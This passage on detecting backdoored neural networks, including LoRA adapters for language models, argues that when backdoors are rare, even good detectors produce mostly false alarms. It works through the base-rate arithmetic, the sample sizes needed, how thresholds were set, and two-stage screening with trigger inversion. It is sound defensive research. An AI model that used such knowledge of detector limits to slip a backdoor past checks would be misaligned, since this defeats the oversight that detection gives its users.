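In most of these experiments, between a tenth and a half of the test networks have backdoors. The share in a public repository is unknown but probably much lower, so a larger fraction of alarms there would be false, even if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

Suppose one network in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector correctly classifies 85% of backdoored networks and 85% of clean ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93, close to Z-PEFT's average on held-out attacks. The share of flagged networks that really have a backdoor is

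$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.85}{0.001 \times 0.85 + 0.999 \times 0.15} \approx 0.0056,$$

or about one in 177. In a repository of 100,000 networks, the detector would flag 85 of the 100 backdoored networks and 14,985 clean ones.

A clean verdict is more reliable, but mainly because backdoors are rare. Among networks the detector does not flag, about one in 5,700 has a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 before the test.

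For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could flag only about 0.085% of clean networks, or one in 1,200. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is that low, researchers would need to test about 3,500 independent clean networks, even if the detector flagged none of them. The LoRA detector's test had 50 clean adapters per language model, OCGEC's main tests had 128 clean networks each, and the test set for hierarchical metanetworks had clean networks from 240 training runs.

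The false positive rate also depends on the threshold, which is hard to set for unfamiliar networks. Pitzalis and colleagues set Z-PEFT's threshold using the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set, and point out that the resulting accuracy does not represent what a user would get.

A fast detector can still be useful for choosing which networks to check with a slower method, such as trigger inversion. If the second method is also right 85% of the time on both clean and backdoored networks, and its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, about one in 32 of the networks that both methods flag has a backdoor. That share is lower if both methods tend to wrongly flag the same clean networks.
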